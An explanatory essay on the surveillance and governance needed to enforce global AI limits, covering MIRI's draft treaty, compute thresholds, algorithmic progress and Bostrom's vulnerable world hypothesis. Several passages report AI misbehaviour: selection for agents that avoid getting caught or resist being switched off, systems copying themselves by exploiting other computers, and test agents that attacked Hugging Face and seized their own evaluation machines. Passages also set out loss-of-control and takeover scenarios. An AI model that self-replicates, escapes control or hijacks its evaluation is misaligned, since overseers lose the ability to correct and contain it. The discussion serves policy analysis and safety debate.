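# The surveillance and central power needed to enforce global limits on AI

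## What a global limit on AI would restrict, and why it needs watching

A global limit on artificial intelligence would be a rule, binding on every country, that forbids people to build, alter or run certain AI systems without permission. No such rule is in force in late 2026, but drafts exist. One comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of AI training runs and ban some AI research. The ban would last until somebody works out how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

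Whoever enforces a global limit on AI has to detect violations, which means monitoring chips, buildings, files, or possibly people. How much monitoring the limit needs depends first on what it forbids.

### Training, altering and running

A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer works through a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both require computing power, or compute, and engineers measure the size of a job in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Most of the heavy computation runs on specialised chips. Engineers usually compare these with Nvidia's H100, which cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, based on prices that Scher and colleagues give.

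This example uses assumed round figures. A model with one billion weights is trained on 20 billion word-pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each word-piece, so the total is 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single H100 that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about three and a half days. At two bytes per weight, the finished file is two gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

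Suppose the builder then puts the file on the internet, which makes it an open-weight model. Anyone can download it, and the builder can't withdraw the copies. Someone trains their copy on another 20 million word-pieces, perhaps so that it stops refusing to help with crime. That is a thousandth of the original text, so it takes a thousandth of the compute, or about five minutes on the same chip. Running the model takes even less compute. A 500-word-piece answer takes 10¹² FLOP, at two operations per weight for each word-piece, so the original training run used as much compute as 120 million answers.

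Frontier models are much larger than this, and their developers spend heavily on both initial training and later changes. But making a model still costs more than copying one.

A limit could restrict training new systems, altering existing ones, or running copies, and some of these are much easier to detect than others. Training a frontier system takes thousands of expensive chips. Altering a small model can take minutes on one chip, and a copy can run on any machine with enough memory.

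The MIRI draft focuses on training. MIRI's *Summary* describes a ceiling on training runs, a lower ceiling on post-training (changes made to a model after its main training) and a ban on deploying superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI, and the small model described earlier is well below the size at which monitoring would start.

### How AI systems could evolve

Scher and colleagues want a limit mainly because they expect developers to lose control of a superintelligent system. A different argument concerns populations of AI systems. People copy them, the copies differ, and versions spread when they win users, money or computing power.

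Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, makes this case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI models can meet these conditions without DNA, since companies already customise models for different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and imitate whichever product sells.

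The harder step is to show that selection would favour bad traits. Hendrycks calls these traits "selfishness", meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, intentionally or not. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous rival tells its agent never to get caught. The rival's agent has every option the law-abiding one has, plus a few more that sometimes give it an advantage. Similarly, a firm will keep an agent longer if switching it off would disrupt the firm's daily operations than if it is easy to switch off. Competition between firms and between armies can produce these outcomes even if nobody wants them, and since a generation of software can last minutes, the selection could be very fast. Hendrycks adds that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the competition and so thwart the selection, which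 is a reason to consider a global limit.

Most of this is reasoning from analogy, but there is now a small experiment. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set twenty AI agents to work on arithmetic problems. All ran on the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent with a reworded copy of a profitable agent's instructions took its place. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In a market that charged only for output length, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that write out less of their working get more sums wrong. In eight of the ten runs of this second market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. The agents did not know the payment rule and had no memory, so none of them could have planned the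 result.

The experiment supports the mechanism better than it supports the conclusion. Bad arithmetic isn't selfishness, and the experimenters wrote the market rules and did the copying themselves. Where they paid for accuracy, they mostly got accuracy. (Some of that rise may owe nothing to the market: with no payments at all, accuracy drifted up to 67%, a change that ten runs could not tell apart from chance.)

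The main objection to Hendrycks starts from the point that much depends on who does the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems with domesticated animals. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because breeders decide which dogs have puppies. They argue that selection reliably produces selfishness only when it is blind, and so far humans choose which AI systems to develop, release and drop. Market competition needn't undermine this control. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish crashes. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army might breed for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems "go feral" and start copying themselves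 without human supervision.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who had warned of "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS, argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too. A breeder of complex AI can test only its outward behaviour, they write, and such tests will tend to miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. What seems the better reply is in a diagram from the same PNAS debate, published on a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research news page, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The diagram contrasts farmers, who select for traits that don't affect their control over the animals' breeding, with AI developers, who select for cognitive ability, which may erode control.

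The two camps are closer on how to design a limit, though, than their titles suggest. Boudry and Friederich say that humans must always stay in control of AI reproduction, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. The PNAS abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, proposes to "gate replication" and "treat model variants as genetic material". The camps disagree about urgency. Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers, though they concede that this is not yet evolution. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators have no measure of when a system has become evolvable enough to need such controls.

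The evolutionary argument is about copying and altering AI systems, which took a memory stick and five minutes in the example above. A cap on large training runs slows the arrival of more capable systems, but it does little to stop people copying and altering existing ones.

### Why promises are not enough

Developers could agree to hold back, and some have tried. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause as a reason for common standards. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that its rival Anthropic has delayed the first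 stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

Voluntary restraint gives an advantage to whoever defects. A developer that stops loses customers and investors to one that doesn't, and may well conclude that stopping did nothing for safety. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

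States and companies would have a reason to cheat on a limit, because each advance in AI benefits whoever makes it until the technology becomes capable enough to kill everyone. A state that believed the warnings would have no reason to go that far, but states and companies disagree about the danger, and nobody knows at what level of capability it begins.

Governments have not yet replaced promises about AI with binding rules. At an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, with independent oversight, which suggests that none exists yet. The Brussels Times notes that the agreement several technology executives signed with President Trump in September is mainly about self-regulation. Even on the narrower issue of weapons that pick their own targets, states agreed on 21 November only to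 keep talking for two more years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their own draft does not yet exist.

### Verification and surveillance

If the parties were willing to limit AI, each would want proof that the others were complying. Arms control offers a model for checking this, called verification. A state declares its facilities, inspectors visit them, and cameras and sensors remain after the inspectors leave. The MIRI draft would require owners of any sizeable cluster of AI chips to move it into a monitored facility, and MIRI wants few enough of these facilities for monitoring to be practical. Under this model, the people observed work at known sites, and their government has consented to the monitoring.

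Surveillance of a population, by contrast, means watching people who have declared nothing and whom nobody suspects, in order to find the few who are breaking the rule. It covers homes, messages and bank accounts because a violation could be in any of them. An extreme version is the "high-tech panopticon" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined, in which everyone wears a device that AI monitors in real time.

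Inspecting a declared site can establish whether its owner is telling the truth about that site, but not that there are no others. To find hidden chips, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records and mandatory reporting with state intelligence gathering, monitoring of power consumption, whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Several of these methods gather information about people who own no AI chips. They suit a search for large, expensive equipment that uses a lot of electricity, but not for a two-gigabyte file on a private laptop. To find every copy of such a file, a state would have to inspect private laptops.

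The first question about any proposed limit is how many sites, machines and people its enforcers would have to watch, and what they would still miss. They might have to watch a few hundred buildings or most of the world's computers, depending on whether the limit covers training, altering or running AI models, and on how small a violation they have to catch.

An authority that can enter any data centre or read any hard drive can use that access for purposes that have nothing to do with AI. The MIRI draft gives final authority to a council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues list "some pathways for authoritarian risk" among the drawbacks of their plan. They judge this risk to be smaller than it is on the present course, and they include mass surveillance and police-state oppression using advanced AI among the technology's dangers.

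## Bostrom's case for total surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom examines what kind of danger could make it reasonable for an enforcer to watch everybody. He writes about dangerous inventions in general and mentions AI mostly in passing. He offers one reason in favour of mass surveillance and stronger global governance, but does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against.

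### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology once it exists.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but the physicist Leo Szilard didn't know that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's history, a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough. A government could close its physics departments, but some of the banned students would guess why, and scientists abroad would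 find the secret for themselves. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Sooner or later a few people would build bombs and destroy many cities.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

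The default condition is roughly the present world. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly object to the act. No institution reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many people are self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

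### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom calls the easy bomb a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will cause devastation with it. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a germ that kills billions, one team would be enough to cause the devastation.

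In Type 2a, or "safe first strike", a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation, and ordinary incentives push them towards doing it even if none of them are fanatics. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find, so neither gained much by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have fired for fear that the other was about to.

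In Type 2b, "worse global warming", many actors each do a little damage for ordinary gain. For example, if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, everyone's driving and heating together could warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.

Type 0 covers accidents. In 1954 American scientists tested a bomb that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would not add to the explosion. A comparable mistake about a more dangerous technology could end civilisation. Bostrom reserves this type for cases where well-coordinated people would have gone ahead anyway, believing that the technology would do more good than harm. If they go ahead because a rival might get there first, he counts the case as Type 2a.

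### Why milder remedies fall short

Bostrom thinks a general halt to technological development is unrealistic, and would do so much harm that it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. This would allow more time to prepare, but it would not solve the problem if attack stays easier than defence. A global limit on AI would be a targeted restraint of this kind, and enforcing it would still require policing and governance.

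Changing people's motives does little to reduce the Type 1 risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut it by only 5 or 10%. Suppose the residual contains 10,000 people. Nobody knows how many of them a future technology would need before it devastated civilisation, so assume the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, which makes a number between 1 and 10 as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. Cutting the group to 5,000 then helps only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of about 7.5%.

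Changing motives would help more in Type 2a, where persuading two or three governments could be enough. Type 2b is harder because even a small temptation can lead many people to act harmfully. Bostrom guesses that half the world's people might take a harmful action that saved them less than 1% of their yearly income.

Bostrom also considers secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and greater caution. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the idea. Control of materials works well when the ingredients are rare, but not when they are as common as glass. Deterrence doesn't stop people who are willing to die, and one actor's caution doesn't make the others careful.

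The two remaining remedies are preventive policing, by which a state stops grave acts before anyone carries them out, and global governance strong enough to make unwilling states cooperate. Some dangers require both. If releasing a germ once could kill billions, a country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom argues that the two remedies together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. He adds that they could also do great harm, for instance if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, and that the strength of the case for them depends on how probable the hypothesis is.

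### The panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very intensive preventive policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that face in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "freedom officer" in a 24-hour monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

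To protect privacy, software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised recording, and the authorities receive the original only if at least ten of them vote to investigate. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

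Governments and AI companies already argue over the use of AI for surveillance. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Mounk and Ball discuss a contract under which Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US defence department. The contract restricted the models' use for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. According to Ball, the department found such limits too onerous and designated Claude a supply-chain risk when Anthropic refused to drop these two.

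Bostrom doubts that a state could safely wait for a black ball to appear before building anything like the panopticon. The system would take many years to build, but a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction at any time, which might leave only hours or days to respond. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that even an idle system would make oppression more likely, and calls it "turnkey totalitarianism". Designers could reduce the danger by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates, though he leaves open how well that would work.

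### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if the yearly cost per person fell to around $140, states could monitor everyone in the world for less than 1% of world GDP. The $140 figure is hypothetical, and he does not break it down. Monitoring 8.2 billion people at that rate would cost $1.15 trillion a year, which is below 1% of world GDP only if world GDP exceeds about $115 trillion.

Whether it does depends on how world output is measured. For illustration, output might be $115 trillion at market exchange rates and $200 trillion at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. The bill would then be 1% of output by the first measure and just under 0.6% by the second. The second percentage is fair only if monitoring also costs fewer dollars in poorer countries. Reviewers' wages would be lower there, but most imported cameras and chips wouldn't be cheaper.

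The world average of $140 is 0.2% of income for someone who earns $70,000 a year but 14% for someone who earns $1,000, so rich countries would probably have to pay for much of the system. Still, if $140 is roughly right, money is not the main obstacle, because governments could find it if they were frightened enough, and Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing crime.

### What it would get wrong

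Accuracy is a harder problem. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. At exactly one in a million, a world of 8.2 billion people would contain 8,200 plotters. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, it would produce 820,000 false alarms a day. That error rate seems low for software that has to interpret everything a person does all day.

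Even if all 8,200 plotters gave themselves away on the same day, the officers would face a hundred false alarms for each real one. Bostrom happens to use the same ratio for what the public would tolerate. He thinks that after bombs had ruined a few great cities, there would likely be strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Plotters, however, don't give themselves away every day, while the software would keep raising false alarms, about 299 million a year. If each plotter does one visibly suspicious thing a year, false alarms would outnumber real ones by 36,500 to one.

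Finding staff to review the alarms would be manageable, since at ten minutes each, a day's alarms would occupy about 17,000 officers on eight-hour shifts. Judging the alarms accurately enough would be harder. To imprison no more than a hundred innocent people per plotter over the year, the officers would have to clear 99.7% of the false alarms without also clearing the real plotters. The more readily they accept innocent explanations, the more plotters they will release by mistake.

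If the software and the officers together catch 99% of the plotters, 82 still get through. In the world of easy bombs, that could mean 82 destroyed cities, and if the weapon is a germ that kills billions, even one plotter getting through is too many. Type 1 therefore requires near-perfect prevention, but the more readily the system flags people, the more innocent people will be accused. In practice, errors would also affect some people more than others. A chemist who handles unusual substances at work might set off an alarm every week.

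### Objections to the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). He complains that Bostrom looks for new reasons to want more governance but not for new dangers in it. Bostrom says in the paper that he leaves out the drawbacks because people already know them, not because they are weak. The omission is therefore not dishonest, but it means that his argument alone can't determine what policy to adopt.

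Hanson also doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. Many people in technology say that small groups can do ever more damage with bombs, germs or hacking, but he had not seen a data series that showed this. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. This is good evidence against the idea that the world is already becoming more dangerous. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns capabilities that nobody has yet. Past data would not show their effects, just as it would have shown no deaths from nuclear weapons before August 1945.

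Hanson's remaining worry is that extreme cases lead to bad policy. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues similarly about AI that new risks usually resemble old ones and call for less sweeping measures than alarmed people think. This seems right about a universal surveillance system built against a danger that nobody has identified. The argument is weaker against a limit on one known technology, because people can examine how that technology could cause a disaster.

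Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute takes the hypothesis more seriously. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet whose inhabitants have no reason to suspect that it is vulnerable. It has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, and they have never seen fire because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so once the inhabitants understood the chemistry, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the sands alight. Nielsen says he has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

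The vulnerable world hypothesis is also hard to test. Nielsen points out that it covers all possible technologies and the ways they combine. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that catastrophically dangerous capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and observes that people's choice between the two depends a good deal on their professional background. He is extremely hesitant about the panopticon and suspects there are other ways out, though he doesn't yet know which is the most promising. He also asks whether someone could design surveillance that catches catastrophic plots while giving very strong guarantees of liberty. He argues that there must be room for improvement because past systems had so little outside oversight. He offers no design, so this remains a question for research.

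Better defences might also reduce the danger without total surveillance. Cheap vaccines and good masks might blunt an engineered germ, and if every dangerous invention has an antidote, faster research could make the world safer by producing antidotes sooner. But a newly discovered vaccine still has to reach eight billion people, and an attacker has to succeed only once. More troublingly, a government able to see everything may not use that power to protect anyone. Bostrom explains what such a government could prevent, but he says much less about what would make it do so.

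Total surveillance might also create enemies. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism pushes people into the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect. By Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling the residual would add only about as much risk as halving it removes, so a panopticon that worked could contain the extra enemies. One that was oppressive but failed to catch some of them might leave the world worse off. Ćirković would rather start by mapping which technologies are possible and which are dangerous, so that nobody has to develop them without knowing the risks.

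### What kind of danger AI is

Bostrom places the race to build superintelligence under Type 2a. In a note he describes a leading developer that must either launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help much with this type of danger. It might make treaties easier to verify, but it might also make conflict worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states with firm control over their own people. The remedy is an agreement among the few states and companies that can compete, with some way to check on them.

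AI would become a Type-1 danger if one person with a laptop could use it to kill millions, or could release a system that nobody could stop. Enforcers would then need near-perfect prevention. Encryption would not hide what people did from the panopticon because, as Bostrom notes, its cameras would see whatever they typed and whatever was on their screens. But the tags monitor people, so they could record someone starting an AI agent but not what the agent then did for a month on a rented server. Enforcers would have to monitor the machines as well.

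A disaster might not need a malicious person. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability to escape human control, and a malfunction or a misaligned goal is enough to cause the disaster. By Bostrom's test, this is a Type 0 disaster, an accident, only if developers would have gone ahead even without rivals. OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause as a reason for common limits, which suggests that competition is at least part of the problem.

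The evolutionary worry from the previous section looks most like Type 2b, since no single company's choice of AI agent matters much, but together the choices could fill the economy with systems that are hard to switch off. Bostrom does not think worse global warming would require stopping every polluter, because dangerous emissions take time to build up, the authorities can punish polluters afterwards, and a few violations are tolerable. If AI were the same, enforcers could watch the companies with the most users and leave hobbyists alone.

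The comparison with carbon dioxide emissions fails once AI systems can copy themselves. A tonne of carbon dioxide doesn't produce more carbon dioxide, so a violator who emits a thousandth of the total does about a thousandth of the harm. But if a self-copying program doubled in number every week, one copy would become more than a thousand in ten weeks. Enforcement would also select for copies that are hard to find, because inspectors would delete the ones they found while the rest kept multiplying. Punishing the person who released the first copy would not remove the others.

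People disagree about how close this is. Paul Christiano, who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, warns that a large group of uncontrolled AI models might try to bring down a government as early as 2027, and could succeed. The summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), by Christiano and Wiblin, compares such an attempt with a recent incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face and took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks the agents acted almost as they would in a takeover, except that they didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control. Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. For enforcers, volition matters less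 than whether one escaped system could spread or do irreversible harm. If it could, they face the demands of Type 1, whatever the developers' motives were. Otherwise, they can tolerate some cheating and concentrate on states and large companies.

The surveillance needed to enforce limits on AI would depend on what a violator needs. A frontier training run takes thousands of specialized chips, which are rather like plutonium because they are hard to obtain and easier to track. But a small model can be run or altered on an ordinary computer, which is closer to the glass and batteries in Bostrom's thought experiment about homemade nuclear weapons, because so many people already have one.

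## Where to set the limit, and how fast it reaches ordinary computers

The limit on training determines how small a computer the enforcers have to worry about. The draft by Scher and colleagues caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could do runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under monitoring, and anyone could do smaller runs without asking. Post-training has a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP, which MIRI repeats in its May 2026 summary. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so the lower cap would apply to someone who downloads one of today's open-weight models and trains it further.

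If a developer uses 20 word-pieces of text for each weight, as with the small model described earlier, a model with nine billion weights takes about 10²² FLOP to train, and one with 90 billion takes about 10²⁴. Many companies have already exceeded that. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025.

Treaties with the same thresholds can require very different amounts of supervision. Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP must show officials its code and training data, then wait for written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same thresholds but only requires the developer to report the run. If the agency doesn't respond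 within 30 days, training can begin.

### From FLOP to chips

A FLOP limit applies to total computation, so even a slow computer can break it by running for long enough. The draft therefore adds a limit on hardware. Anyone who has more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or links that many to work together, has a covered chip cluster and must declare it and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university lab.

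Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two main thresholds:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |

They assume that each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which they call realistic but optimistic. This is two and a half times the rate assumed for the small model earlier, mainly because they assume less precise arithmetic, which is faster. At the slower rate, 16 chips would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

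The minimum number of chips needed to break a limit is the limit divided by 10¹⁵, the FLOP each chip performs per second, and then by the number of seconds the violator is willing to wait. Over two years, breaking a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 16 chips. Breaking a limit of 10²⁶ takes 1,600 chips, which would cost nearly $50 million. A limit of 10²² takes about a sixth of a chip, roughly a home computer, since MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer machines. Each tenfold cut in the limit means monitoring machines a tenth of the size, and there are many more small machines than large ones.

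The two-year figure is a guess at how long a violator would wait. Someone willing to wait four years would need only eight H100s, and a footnote to the sister treaty describes 16 as twice the limit that the book calls clearly safe. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit may have to drop to eight, but they chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. They point out that the negotiators of the 1963 test ban likewise left out underground nuclear tests because those were hard to detect.

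People could also pool their chips. Ten owners with 16 H100s each could together do 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if they found a way to train efficiently over the internet. The draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, wherever they are, but none of the ten owners would have had to declare anything before pooling their chips. This is one reason the draft also bans research into distributed training.

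The post-training limit is the easiest of the bans to break. With 16 undeclared chips, half a million dollars of equipment, a violator can do 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, enough to make a banned alteration to an existing model. Training a banned new model on the same equipment would take two years.

### How the limit shrinks

All of these figures are based on today's training methods. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a limit that is safe this year may be too high in five years.

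Suppose that a 10²⁴ FLOP run is just large enough to produce a dangerous model, and that the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor *g* each year. Training such a model in two years takes 16 H100s at first and 16/*gᵗ* after *t* years. A single H100 is enough after ln 16 / ln *g* years. By MIRI's figure, 16 H100s have the capacity of 48 to 160 home computers, so one home computer is enough after ln 48 / ln *g* to ln 160 / ln *g* years.

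| Yearly factor *g* | Years until one H100 is enough | Years until a home computer is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| 60 | 0.7 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The owner would still have to run the machine for two years, but by then nobody outside the house would have much reason to notice.

This illustration is pessimistic in one respect, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling below the level at which they expect danger, to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. The size of that buffer is unknown because nobody knows where danger starts. If danger starts at 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, every date in the table moves later by ln 100 / ln *g* years, which is 4.2 years at *g* = 3 but only 1.1 years at *g* = 60.

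Also, *g* is unlikely to stay constant for long. If the compute needed fell threefold every year for 20 years, a run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take a single H100 less than a second. There must be a minimum, but Scher and colleagues suspect that it is far below current practice, because people learn from much less data than AI models do.

### How fast is algorithmic progress?

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023, on two standard collections of text, to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, so it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months gives yearly factors between 1.8 and 5.3. A recalculation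 with updated data widened this range to between 1.5 and 64, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmarks, which are tests of what models can do. Models master most benchmarks within a few years or even months, so no single one covers a long period. The study therefore puts all the models and benchmarks on one scale, much as a school could compare pupils who took different exams if enough other pupils had taken both. In Epoch AI's table of estimates, the study's main method gives a factor of 6 a year, with intervals that run from 2 to 50 across different families of models. Two other methods in the study give 10 and 20.

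MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate of how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The median of these lines shows the compute falling by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives about 60. The post's overall judgement is about 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

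Some of the lines rest on only two models, and in the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* the yearly factors for different scores range from about 2 to 30,000. A critic in the comments took this as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also wrongly blamed the results on two models whose makers had used a lot of compute inefficiently. Without those two models, the weighted average falls only to 44 and the median stays at 16. The critic's other complaints are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer "reasoning" models do more of their computing when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Still, the critic agreed that a yearly factor of 3 is too low for catching up.

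The Epoch AI author, who worked on some of these estimates, guesses a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". On the simple calculation, that interval means a home computer could be enough in one to seven years.

The right rate also depends on what the limit is meant to prevent. Developers catch up quickly in part through distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Someone who wants to rebuild the abilities of today's best models on a small cluster can distill those models, so the rates of 16 to 60 seem relevant. But distillation alone can't make the small model more capable than the larger one, so the lower estimates are probably a better guide for a superintelligence that nobody has built.

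### Would a cap slow progress by itself?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give some reason to think the limit would shrink more slowly. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade and measured how much compute each innovation saved. Even with generous allowances for what they didn't test, the innovations together reduced the compute needed at small scale by a factor of less than 100, while Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

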